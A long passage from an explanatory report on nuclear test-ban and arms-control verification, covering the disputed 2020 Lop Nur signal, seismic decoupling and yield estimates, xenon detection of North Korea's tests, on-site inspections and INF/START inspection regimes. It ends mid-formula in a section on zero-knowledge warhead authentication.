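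Kitov's search does not rule out a test. A computer produced the list, and no analyst has reviewed it. He also took his templates from a bulletin of events that starts in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test, so a decoupled explosion in a new tunnel could easily have matched none of them.

Satellite images did not settle the matter either. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial pictures of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But two pictures taken three months apart, covering only part of a large site, could have missed a good deal of activity. Rodgers and Bermudez also found no event at Lop Nur in public earthquake catalogues, although these may have missed the magnitude 2.75 signal because it was so small.

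*Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, lists other innocent explanations. China may have set off a large conventional explosion, or carried out a permitted experiment that involved no nuclear chain reaction. The paper also cites the false alarm over the 1997 Kara Sea earthquake. Against an innocent explanation, it notes American reports that China has blocked the CTBTO's access to data from seismic sensors in China. It also suggests that the US government must have been confident in the allegation because members of Congress with access to the intelligence have not disputed it, though their silence is weak evidence.

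The public record makes an explosion plausible. It contains nothing to show that the explosion was nuclear.

### How large could it have been?

If the event was a test, its yield depends almost entirely on the cavity. The Balapan relation gives a rough idea. If the cavity makes the waves D times smaller, the magnitude falls by log₁₀ D, so

$$m_b = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10}Y - \log_{10}D$$

With D = 1 and a magnitude of 2.75, the yield Y is about 0.005 kt, or 5 tonnes. The table gives the yield for larger reductions. Its last column treats D as a reduction in apparent yield, as Liang does, so its values are 5 tonnes multiplied by D.

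| Reduction | Where the figure comes from | Yield if D applies to the waves | Yield if D applies to apparent yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bomb in contact with rock | 5 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| 5 to 10 | Tunnel-like cavities | 50 to 120 tonnes | 27 to 54 tonnes |
| 20 to 40 | Hard rock | 290 to 740 tonnes | 110 to 220 tonnes |
| 70 | Salt, as in STERLING | 1.6 kt | 380 tonnes |

These figures are rough. They extrapolate from the Balapan relation, which seismologists fitted to much larger tests at a different site. A magnitude from a single station could also easily be wrong by 0.2, which changes the yield by a factor of nearly two. For a bomb in contact with rock, the Nevada relation gives 36 tonnes instead of 5. Dando estimated tens of tonnes for a bomb in contact with rock, and hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton for one in a large cavity.

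The 1.6 kt result is the least likely. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the area suitable for decoupling because Lop Nur is a salt lake, but Liang notes that China conducted its past tests there in granite and other rock. A salt lake on the surface is not evidence that thick salt surrounds the tunnels. If China did conduct a test, the figures for hard rock or a tunnel are more plausible, and they range from a few tens of tonnes to several hundred.

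### The Nevada experiments

On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, set off a chemical explosion in a tunnel at its Nevada site. NNSA (2026) said the experiment was meant to improve detection of decoupled explosions, and again accused China of conducting such tests. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reported that China had called the allegation "entirely unfounded".

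*A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes the series to which the explosion belongs. The plan is to fire three identical charges of about 13.6 tonnes in the same tunnel complex. For the first, which NNSA (2023) announced on 18 October 2023, the team packed the charge in sand so that the shock passed directly into the rock. Seismometers recorded it at least 300 km away. The team planned a fully decoupled explosion for 2026 and a partly decoupled one for 2027. NNSA did not say which one it carried out in September, but the schedule and the agency's description both point to the fully decoupled one.

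In this design, the charge and the surrounding geology stay almost the same while the chamber changes. If a station records a wave 30 times smaller from the second explosion than from the first, most of the difference should come from the decoupling. The team can then check how the reduction varies with distance and wave frequency, and whether its computer models predicted it. Other instruments record sound, electromagnetic signals and the weather. The charges also contain tracer gases, including radioactive xenon, which show how gas moves through rock that the explosion has damaged to different degrees. The team also wants to find out whether combining wave and gas measurements can reveal that somebody used a cavity. Seismic waves alone may not, since a muffled large explosion can look much like an ordinary small one.

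NNSA announced no results in September. The project withholds the data from each experiment for two years, so outsiders are unlikely to get these recordings before autumn 2028. The recordings will apply most directly to chemical explosions in Nevada's volcanic rock. A nuclear explosion is far hotter and releases its energy faster, and the granite at Lop Nur transmits waves differently.

### Who gained, and at what yields

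Multiplying the smallest explosion that monitors can find by the reduction in apparent yield gives a rough ceiling on what a tester could hide. In early 1959 American officials thought that the Geneva network could identify explosions of 20 kt, and Latter's reduction factor was 300, which gives 6,000 kt. By the late 1960s the threshold was 1 to 4 kt and the best measured reduction was 70, so the ceiling was 70 to 280 kt. The network of 2007 could detect 90 to 220 tonnes in Asia, so the ceiling there was about 6 to 15 kt in salt and 2 to 9 kt in hard rock, before allowing for leaks, visible digging or bad luck.

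Monitors have therefore gained a great deal at high yields. Most of the gain came from seismology, which lowered the detection threshold about a hundredfold, while experiments lowered the estimate of how much a cavity weakens the signal only about fourfold. Evaders have made little comparable progress. Governments have acknowledged very few nuclear tests in cavities, and the basic idea has not changed since 1959.

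Below about 100 tonnes, the evader still has the advantage. Liang, summarising the 2012 study, reports that tests of this size can help a state check the safety of its weapons and develop simple low-yield devices, while tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kt can help it improve and prove more compact designs. Whether a test in that upper range is detected probably depends on the rock at the test site and the distance to the nearest good seismic station.

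More sensitive seismometers would help less with the smallest tests than they did with larger ones. In 1959 monitors could not detect a small test. In 2020 a station 720 km away recorded an event that might have been a small test, and six years later governments still disagree about what it was. An on-site inspection might resolve a case like this, but it could cover at most 1,000 square kilometres, which is too small an area to include both of the CTBTO's locations for the event. No state can demand an inspection until nine more countries ratify the treaty, including China and the United States.

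## Proving that an explosion was nuclear

Seismic waves cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough charge of TNT produces the same waves. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s 2009 Nuclear Test* reports that Geoffrey Forden, a scientist at MIT, worked out how North Korea could have faked its second test. Four ten-ton truckloads a day would have filled an underground room with 2,500 tons of TNT in about two months. The seismologist Paul Richards thought this technically possible but highly implausible, because all the explosive would have had to go off at once and outsiders would have noticed the preparations.

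Proving that an explosion was nuclear requires detecting the products of fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium atoms. TNT does not create these products. Some of them condense into solids and travel on dust, while others remain gases.

### Dust from tests in the open air

Chemists proved that debris from the first Soviet test in 1949 came from a bomb by analyzing the filters that had caught it. A commercial laboratory dissolved the filters and separated out several radioactive products, including barium, cerium and molybdenum. Each decays at a known rate, so the chemists could calculate when it had formed. The products had all formed at the same moment, which meant they came from a bomb, because a reactor makes them over months. Over the following decades, analysts also used debris to work out a bomb's yield, materials and design.

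This method suited the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 well because fresh debris found outside the testing country was evidence of a violation. In January 1965, a shallow Soviet explosion left a large crater, and some of its debris drifted as far as Japan. The United States asked for an explanation but did not pursue the matter. China, which had not signed the treaty, continued testing in the atmosphere until October 1980.

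The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, where the rock trapped most of the dust. Over several decades, American engineers became better at sealing tests, which protected the public from fallout but also kept the evidence from reaching filters. A well-sealed test releases no dust, although some gas may still seep out.

### The flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to watch for atmospheric nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa. A nuclear fireball in air flashes, dims for a fraction of a second while its shock wave hides it, and brightens again. But the satellite's two light sensors disagreed about the brightness of the second flash, which could happen if the light came from a small object near the satellite. American aircraft found no nuclear debris in air samples from the region.

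In 1980 a panel of scientists appointed by the White House concluded that the flash was probably not nuclear, and suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite. The US Naval Research Laboratory disagreed, because underwater microphones had picked up sounds that it thought came from an explosion near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, but neither has admitted to a test.

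In 2018 the physicists Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that it was a test. They relied partly on iodine-131, a short-lived fission product that an American laboratory had found in the thyroids of Australian sheep slaughtered that autumn. Winds could have carried fallout to where the sheep had grazed. Their evidence makes a test more likely than the panel thought, but one isotope in a few sheep is much weaker evidence than a filter full of fission products with the same date of origin.

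### Finding xenon in the air

Xenon is the most useful gas for detecting a buried test. It hardly reacts with anything, so it can pass through cracks in rock without sticking. Fission produces four radioactive isotopes of xenon (forms with different atomic weights) that last long enough to reach a distant station: xenon-131m, xenon-133, xenon-133m and xenon-135. The "m" marks a nucleus that still has extra energy to release. The atmosphere has no natural background of radioactive xenon, so nearly all that a station finds comes from human activity.

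According to *A new era of nuclear test verification* (Auer and Prior, 2014), an IMS particle station pumps at least 500 cubic metres of air an hour through a filter. A xenon station takes in far less air, at least 0.4 cubic metres an hour, and passes it through charcoal, which separates and concentrates the xenon.

A detector then counts the radioactive decays. Some systems identify each isotope by the energies of its gamma rays. Others count a decay only when a gamma ray and an electron arrive at the same moment, which excludes most background radiation. The Vienna data centre completes its report about three days after a station finishes collecting a sample.

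The quantities are tiny, and the weather changes them enormously. Schoeppner and Plastino (2014), in *Determination of the Global Coverage of the IMS Xenon-133 Component*, estimate that a 1 kt explosion leads to about 10¹⁶ becquerels of xenon-133 within a week, where one becquerel is one decay per second. They assume that 1 per cent escapes. The concentration c at a station is then

$$c = M S$$

where S is the amount released, here 10¹⁴ becquerels, and M is the dilution by the wind. Over the 1,000 km or so that typically separates stations, M lies between about 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁸ per cubic metre. The gas could therefore arrive at anything from 1 becquerel per cubic metre down to 0.0001, before allowing for decay on the way. The stations' design threshold is 0.001. The same leak could thus exceed the threshold a thousandfold or fall short of it by a factor of ten.

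If a sample contains more than one xenon isotope, analysts compare the amounts. A power reactor runs for months, so its longer-lived xenon accumulates while its shorter-lived xenon decays almost as fast as it forms. A bomb makes all its isotopes at once, which leaves relatively more of the short-lived ones. High ratios of xenon-135 or xenon-133m to xenon-133 therefore point to an explosion.

Finally, meteorologists run a weather model backwards from the station to find where the air could have picked up the gas. This identifies only a broad region. They can also run the model forwards from a suspected test, or from a reactor that might have released the gas instead. A seismic location narrows the search, and the xenon provides the evidence of fission that seismic data cannot.

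### Building the network

Hardly any of this equipment existed outside laboratories when the test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996. Researchers from several countries then began the International Noble Gas Experiment to develop machines that could run unattended in the field. Swedish, French and Russian designs came into use. The system at Charlottesville, Virginia, became the first to be certified, on 19 August 2010, according to CTBTO's *Noble gas detection system reaches maturity*.

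The treaty provides for 80 radionuclide stations. All of them collect particles, and 40 will also collect xenon by the time the treaty enters into force. The table shows that installation almost stopped after 2014. The figure for 2019 comes from *Review of scientific publications on radioxenon signals at IMS stations* (Kalinowski, Bourgouin and colleagues, 2019), and the latest figure comes from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

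| Date | Xenon systems installed, of 40 | Certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 10, all experimental | 0 | CTBTO |
| August 2010 | 26 | 1 | CTBTO |
| July 2014 | 30 | 15 | Schoeppner and Plastino |
| End of 2019 | 31 in operation | Not given | Kalinowski and colleagues |
| End of 2025 | 32 | 26 | CTBTO |

The xenon systems have improved more steadily. By 2014 the best could detect concentrations of 0.4 to 0.6 thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre, about half the design threshold. In 2025 the CTBTO installed five next-generation systems that are more sensitive and more reliable. Reliability matters because a cloud of gas may pass a station only once. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that certified xenon systems supplied data about 87 per cent of the time in 2024, compared with almost 96 per cent for particle stations.

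### Xenon from the North Korean tests

North Korea's six tests are the only announced nuclear tests since the network began operating. Seismic stations detected all six, but xenon detection has been much less successful.

When North Korea conducted its nuclear test on 9 October 2006, none of the ten experimental xenon detection systems was nearby, and particle stations in Japan and Alaska found nothing. CTBTO scientists calculated that gas from the test would reach Yellowknife, in northern Canada, on 22 October and peak on the 23rd and 27th. The station there recorded raised levels of xenon-133 on the 21st and 25th, with lower levels in between. The two peaks were four days apart, as predicted, but each came two days early.

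Yellowknife detected only xenon-133, so analysts had no isotope ratio to compare. They had to rely on the weather model and rule out other sources, including a reactor at Chalk River in Canada that made medical isotopes. They also could not date the release precisely from the pattern, because the model predicted the same two peaks for gas that escaped up to two days later.

Air samples collected closer to the test together established that it was nuclear, more firmly than the Yellowknife evidence alone could have. Swedish scientists flew mobile equipment to South Korea and began collecting air within three days. Every sample contained radioactive xenon, and Auer and Prior report both xenon-133 and xenon-133m. The United States also announced finding radioactive debris in air collected on 11 October. According to press reports, American officials concluded from the air samples that the bomb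 had used plutonium.

The second test, on 25 May 2009, was larger than the first, and more xenon stations were operating nearby, but none detected gas from it. Data-centre staff calculated how much xenon a 4 kt explosion would have produced, then modelled the gas's path to estimate what each station would have recorded if it had escaped immediately. They concluded that the ground had contained more than 99.9 per cent of the xenon.

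This figure applies to a leak at the time of the test. Gas that escaped weeks later would have followed different winds and by then lost most of its radioactivity. The Congressional Research Service suggests that North Korea may have learned from its first test or from American experience, used a device large enough to improve containment, or been lucky. Any of these is more plausible than North Korea detonating thousands of tons of TNT, but nobody has published physical proof that the 2009 explosion was nuclear.

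No station found xenon in the first weeks after North Korea's third test, on 12 February 2013. *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System* (Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues, 2014) reports that stations detected xenon-133 and xenon-131m at Takasaki in Japan on 7–8 April and at Ussuriysk in Russia on 12–13 April. The test site had probably released the gas about seven weeks after the explosion.

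The age of the gas shows in its isotopes. If an isotope has a half-life T, the share left after t days is

$$2^{-t/T}$$

The table gives the result for 8 April, 55 days after the test.

| Isotope | Half-life | Share left after 55 days |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.17 hours | Effectively none |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | About 1 in 30 million |
| Xenon-133 | 5.25 days | About 1 in 1,400 |
| Xenon-131m | 11.8 days | About 1 in 25 |

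Xenon-131m decays more slowly than xenon-133, so the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 doubles roughly every nine and a half days. After 55 days it is about 56 times its starting value. An analyst who knows the starting ratio can calculate the date of the explosion. If the assumed starting ratio is wrong by a factor of two, the date is wrong by more than a week.

This simplified calculation treats all the xenon as present at the start, but much of it forms later from radioactive iodine. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so the amount of xenon-131m rises for the first two weeks. The result also depends on whether the xenon stays mixed with the iodine or separates from it underground. Specialists follow the whole decay chain, and Auer and Prior report that the Takasaki sample indicated fission about 50 days earlier, close to the actual date.

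Old xenon from a reactor can also contain a high proportion of xenon-131m, so the ratio alone did not prove that the gas came from the test. But neither station had recorded anything like these samples before, and the winds were consistent with a release from the test site. Ringbom and colleagues call a connection to the test likely. They needed at least two releases to explain all the detections, and could not tell whether the bomb had used uranium or plutonium.

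North Korea tested twice in 2016 and once in 2017. According to Kalinowski and colleagues, only the 2006 and 2013 tests produced xenon detections that analysts immediately connected with the explosions. Later studies have proposed, with varying confidence, that other samples also contain traces from the test site. The network's samples therefore contain either no evidence of the last three tests or evidence that is open to dispute. The 2017 explosion was by far the largest of the six, so a bigger test does not necessarily leak more detectable gas.

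The network found reasonably convincing xenon evidence for two of North Korea's six tests. North Korea announced all six, so governments hardly needed the proof. They would need it much more if a state denied testing, but that state would also have a strong reason to seal its tunnels carefully.

### Xenon from medical isotope plants

More sensitive stations detect more xenon from sources other than nuclear explosions. The largest emitters are a few plants that make radioactive isotopes for hospitals. Schoeppner and Plastino estimate that a typical plant releases 10¹¹ to 10¹³ becquerels of xenon-133 a day, compared with about 10⁹ for a nuclear power station. One isotope plant can release as much as all the world's power reactors combined.

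In 2010 Chalk River was the largest source of xenon-133, releasing about 10¹⁶ becquerels a year. Every four days it released as much as a 1 kt underground test would if 1 per cent of the test's xenon-133 leaked. Chalk River stopped routine production of medical isotopes in 2016, but plants on other continents still make them.

These plants also produce xenon that can look like a bomb's. According to *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017), they typically irradiate pencil-sized pieces of highly enriched uranium for three or four days and then process them within 24 hours. After three and a half days in a reactor, xenon-135 is almost at its maximum activity, but xenon-133 is at only about 37 per cent of its maximum. The ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 is therefore about 2.7 times as high as it would be after months of operation, even before counting xenon that forms from iodine. *Will 37Ar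 emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020) notes that the resulting ratios can be indistinguishable from those of an explosion.

Since June 2013, six producers have pledged to reduce their emissions and share information about them. With these data, analysts can use a weather model to estimate how much a plant contributed to a station's reading and subtract that amount. The CTBTO also measures the background with mobile equipment, and in January 2025 it began operating a third such system in Japan, at Fukuoka. This should make false alarms less common near known plants. A small leak from a test may still be impossible to recognise when a plant's much larger plume passes over the same station.

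Argon-37 could help to resolve such cases. Neutrons from a bomb make it by striking calcium, which is common in rock and soil. It has a half-life of 35 days and almost no civilian sources. *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* examined pressurised water reactors, the most common type. It concluded that only an accidental restart without the gas-removal system could push argon-37 above the natural background at moderate distances. But no automatic system measures argon-37 at IMS stations, so for now it is mainly a tool for on-site inspectors.

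### Searching the site

An on-site inspection could provide proof that a distant station misses. Under the test-ban treaty, a member state would request the inspection, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's Executive Council would have to approve it before inspectors could search the suspected area.

Inspectors would begin by flying over the area to look for disturbed ground. The Congressional Research Service lists melted snow, damaged vegetation and pebbles thrown into bushes among the visible signs. Seismometers could detect small aftershocks as the rock settled, while electrical measurements could reveal a cavity. They would also sample gas in the soil for xenon and argon-37. The strongest evidence would come from drilling into the cavity and finding radioactive debris.

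Inspectors have limited time to measure the gases before they decay. After 55 days, about a third of the argon-37 remains, compared with less than a thousandth of the xenon-133. The disputed signal at Lop Nur dates from 2020, so both gases would have decayed away by now, and inspectors would have to look for longer-lived debris. The CTBTO was still designing its prototype system for processing and measuring argon-37 samples at the end of 2025.

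The CTBTO has rehearsed complete inspections in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. In Jordan, more than 200 experts spent five weeks searching nearly 1,000 square kilometres, using 15 of the 17 permitted techniques. They began with a defined area to search, whereas a real inspection would depend on somebody first detecting the test and roughly locating it. Lassina Zerbo, who then led the organisation, therefore overstated the result when he said the exercise had shown that it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us" (Global Issues, *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test*, 2014).

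The exercise in Namibia ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reported that the organisers shipped in about 150 tonnes of equipment. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reported that teams searched about 900 square kilometres for planted sites. Robert Floyd, Zerbo's successor, explained in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that some of the roughly 250 experts acted as inspectors, while others played the inspected state and the states that had requested the inspection. He said the organisers placed physical evidence on the ground but used no nuclear material. Such an exercise can expose problems with equipment, teamwork and negotiation, but it is a weaker test of whether inspectors could find a faint leak from a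 real explosion.

No state can demand a real inspection yet, because the Executive Council that would approve it will exist only once the treaty enters into force. Monitoring stations can already operate because their host states consent to them. Of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it enters into force, 35 have done so, down from 36 before Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, Floyd told Kommersant that Russian experts were taking part in the Namibian exercise.

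A state accused of testing could still invite inspectors voluntarily. It might one day also use a neutrino detector to show that an explosion at its test site was only chemical. Fission releases a burst of neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. Benevides Rodrigues, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield*, calculate how much fission could be ruled out if a detector recorded no neutrinos in the ten seconds after an explosion. If a given amount of fission would produce three detections on average, the chance of recording none is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, so recording none would rule out that amount with 95 per cent confidence.

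To set a useful limit on how much fission occurred, a neutrino detector would need an active mass of between about a tonne and tens of thousands of tonnes, depending on its distance from the explosion and the amount of fission to exclude. Nobody has yet observed neutrinos from a nuclear explosion. Benevides Rodrigues and colleagues considered distances of up to 100 km and found the method poorly suited to longer distances, so in most countries the detector would have to be on the suspected state's territory.

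## Counting missiles and warheads on site

States have disputed the right to inspect a suspected test site since 1958, and none yet has that right under the test-ban treaty. Western delegates in Geneva wanted every unexplained seismic event to lead to an on-site inspection. The Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. In February 1960 the United States proposed a yearly quota instead, probably 30 per cent of unexplained events, or about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. By March 1961 the Soviet Union was offering three, according to Richards and Zavales.

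### The quarrel over numbers

Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy in December 1962 accepting inspections in principle, but he apparently believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered to settle for two to four a year. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy had hoped that Moscow would respond to this concession by raising its old figure of two or three. Khrushchev answered that inspections were unnecessary in general and that he was offering two or three only to reach an agreement.

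Khrushchev feared that inspectors would spy, so Kennedy offered any reasonable precautions on their journey to the site. Khrushchev also seemed to want inspections confined to earthquake zones, but Kennedy refused because an unexplained seismic event where earthquakes are rare would be especially suspicious.

The gap between the two numbers mattered less than it seemed. American researchers then expected 10 to 15 unexplained seismic events above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there were 12, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose events at random. Three inspections would have a 25 per cent chance of including the test, and nine would have a 75 per cent chance. But even with only three inspections a year, a state that tested once a year for three years would face a 58 per cent chance of at least one visit to a test site.

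Richards and Zavales conclude that Kennedy would probably have lacked the Senate votes for a full test ban even if he had found a number that Moscow would accept.

### Why Moscow changed its mind

Soviet policy began to shift in 1986 under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted arms agreements to support his reforms at home. That year Moscow let American scientists put seismometers near its Kazakh test site. In September it signed the Stockholm Document, which let four-person teams of officers inspect other countries' large military exercises.

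The larger change came in 1987. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019) show some of the reasoning. Moscow had refused to sign a treaty on intermediate-range missiles unless it also got limits on long-range weapons and missile defences. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to drop this condition. Yakovlev argued that a politically weakened President Reagan would agree to nothing in his last two years without a major Soviet initiative. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, which would damage its image in Europe. The Politburo agreed the next day.

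In March the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, and was surprised when Moscow accepted. In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more thorough verification than the Americans were prepared for. Later that year Time reported that American negotiators had eased their demands for strict inspections. They probably did so because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same rights at American sites. Gorbachev recalled in The Moscow Times (2012) that his side had insisted on monitoring a missile plant in Utah if Americans were to monitor a Soviet one.

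Inspectors could have counted missiles and measured them with a tape in 1963, so new instruments don't explain the change. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, argue that better relations between the two countries produced the treaties of this period, not the reverse.

### An inspection step by step

Inspections under the 1987 INF Treaty started from a declaration. A 126-page appendix gave the locations of 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, with drawings and map coordinates.

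The official history of the American inspection agency quotes the head of the Soviet inspectorate on the timetable for inspections. Inspectors flew to an agreed point of entry without revealing which site they wanted to see. They had up to 24 hours to name it, and their hosts then had up to nine hours to take them there. The inspection could last 24 hours. Nine hours is long enough to drive a launcher out of a base, but the crew would then have had to hide it from satellites.

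At the site, inspectors counted the missiles and launchers and compared them with standard measurements. To set those standards, an American team had gone to six Soviet sites in 1988 and measured the length, width, height and weight of one missile and one launcher of each type, picked at random. The inspectors then wrote a report. An official of the American agency said in *Challenges for the 1990s* that he sent his findings to Washington, where others judged compliance.

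Inspectors under New START also counted warheads. The hosts first told the inspectors how many missiles, bombers and warheads were at the base. The inspectors could check the serial number on each weapon and choose a missile to examine. The hosts then exposed the front of that missile, with covers over the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. Ifft notes that inspectors could hold a neutron detector to any object the hosts said was not nuclear.

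### Three treaties compared

The table compares inspections under the three treaties. The New START total of 324 is calculated by assuming that both sides used their full quotas for nine years. Ifft reported in 2014 that they were doing so.

| | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years with inspections | 1988–2001 | 1994–2009 | 2011–2020 |
| Kinds | First count of all sites, short-notice visits, destruction of missiles, closed sites, factory gates | 11 types, including warhead counts and factory gates | Two types: sites with deployed weapons and sites with non-deployed ones |
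| Yearly quota for each side | 20 short-notice visits, later 15, then 10 | 15 to check data, 10 to count warheads, others as needed | 10 at sites with deployed weapons, 8 at the others |
| Number carried out | 1,391 | More than 1,100 | About 320 |
| Main dispute | Russian 9M729 cruise missile | Russian RS-24 missile | Russian refusal to resume inspections |

In the first 60 days of INF inspections, in the summer of 1988, American teams inspected 129 Soviet sites and Soviet teams inspected 21 American ones. Together they recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items. By 2001, according to the Acronym Institute, the United States had carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and later Russia had carried out 540.

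Each side also kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had built the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still built the SS-25, a long-range missile that it allowed. About 30 Americans lived beside the plant, patrolled its fence and watched its gate day and night. Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna in Utah. According to FAS, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left that plant each week. American officials had to declare any departing vehicle large enough to hold the first stage of a Pershing II, a banned American missile. Soviet inspectors then measured the cargo with a tape and a fixed rod.

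Missiles left Votkinsk in closed canisters on railcars, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan. It measured each missile's second stage, which was enough to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25. The machine was ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials objected to the safety procedures and to how the Americans would store the recordings.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate, and the American commander asked to scan the missile. According to FAS, it sat in a building under American watch for eight days while the two governments argued. On 9 March Soviet officials took it away without a scan, though they opened the canister to let the inspectors look inside. Two more missiles left unscanned the same day. Secretary of State James Baker protested, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. By the end of the month, when the inspectors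 had been at Votkinsk for nearly 21 months, the scanner was running under revised procedures.

Permanent monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START until 2009. Ifft reports that inspectors there checked more than 100,000 road vehicles and 11,000 railcars over 21 years, or about 13 vehicles and one or two railcars a day. New START dropped permanent monitoring.

### Disputes that inspectors could not settle

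START I barred each side from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The treaty required a new type to differ visibly from the old one, but the two missiles were essentially identical. The two governments settled the matter in the treaty's commission by agreeing that Russia would mark the launchers with paint and attach a red box to each RS-24 canister. Podvig and Woolf consider the RS-24 a probable violation, which the United States apparently chose not to pursue. They consider it militarily significant because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have.

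In the dispute over the 9M729 cruise missile, the United States said that Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range of more than 500 km, which the treaty permitted for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It said Russia then tested the same missile over a shorter distance from a truck and deployed it on land. Russia replied that the missile in the long-range tests was a different one. The United States had evidence that the two were identical, and showed it to some allies but not to Russia.

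INF inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had no right to inspect the missile. Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (December 2018) reported that Moscow would not allow it. An inspection might have shown how much fuel the missile could hold, but not what Russia had fired years earlier. Podvig and Woolf also point out that the treaty defined a cruise missile's range vaguely and that its inspection rules were designed for 1980s missiles. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

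### What 18 inspections can find

New START inspectors could check only a sample of what each side declared. Suppose a state declares 100 items, five of the declarations are false, and inspectors check 18 items at random. They miss every false one only if all five are among the 82 items they leave alone. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

$$P = 1 - \frac{82\times81\times80\times79\times78}{100\times99\times98\times97\times96} \approx 0.64$$

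This is another form of the formula for the dummy fuel bundles. With one false declaration, the chance of detection falls to 18 per cent, and with ten it rises to 88 per cent. Inspectors would need to check 37 items to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of five false declarations.

The odds of detection also rise over time, even if inspectors don't check more items each year. If the five false declarations stay in place and inspectors draw a new sample of 18 each year, the chance of finding at least one is 87 per cent after two years and 95 per cent after three. A state planning a long violation has to consider those figures rather than the first year's 64 per cent.

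Real inspections were weaker than this example because only the ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons could include a warhead count, normally on one missile. If five missiles in 100 carried extra warheads, the ten counts in a year would have a 42 per cent chance of exposing at least one of them. Over three years, the chance would be 80 per cent.

Random sampling also cannot find anything left off the list, however many inspections the treaty allows. START I let each side demand inspections at suspect sites, but Ifft reports that neither side needed them. New START did not include them.

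### Confirming that an object is a warhead

American and Russian treaties have never limited warheads in storage. They counted missiles and bombers, which are larger and less secret, and rules or inspections determined how many warheads were deployed on them. Under New START, inspectors sometimes had to confirm that an object was not nuclear, and a neutron detector was enough for that. If a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would instead have to confirm that an object in a container was a real warhead and not a lump of radioactive metal.

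Detailed measurements could settle this but would reveal the weapon's design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to build them, so an inspector from such a state must not learn the design.

Inspectors have two main ways to test whether an object is a warhead. They can look for attributes that any warhead of a certain kind should have, such as a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium. Gamma rays show the plutonium's grade, and the timing of its neutrons helps to show its mass. However, a state could build a fake with the right attributes from spare plutonium. Inspectors can instead compare the object with a template, the radiation pattern of a warhead they already accept as genuine. This method is harder to fool, but somebody has to supply a genuine warhead to make the template, and the template has to be protected because it is secret.

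Either test can use an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurements but shows only a green or red light. The host must be sure that the device does not leak secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that nobody has rigged it to show green.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan to put surplus weapons material under IAEA monitoring. Mayhew and colleagues report that it produced a system for checking attributes behind an information barrier, but only for plutonium. The partners never settled how inspectors could authenticate the equipment, and political support faded.

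Britain and Norway then studied how a state without nuclear weapons could take part in verification. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear state and Britain the non-nuclear one, with a radioactive cobalt source in place of a warhead. The teams could practise following a container through dismantlement and negotiating access to rooms, but they could not test whether their instruments would recognise a real weapon. The two countries later continued the work with the United States and Sweden, and a United Nations expert group on the subject is due to start work in 2027.

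Zero-knowledge methods try to avoid recording the secret at all. They take their name from a technique in cryptography for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 the Princeton researchers Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston, with the computer scientist Boaz Barak, proposed a version for warheads. A neutron beam passes through the object to an array of detectors, which the host has secretly loaded with counts beforehand. If a genuine warhead would let N neutrons reach a detector, the host loads it with M − N, so the final reading is

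$$(M-N)+N = M$$

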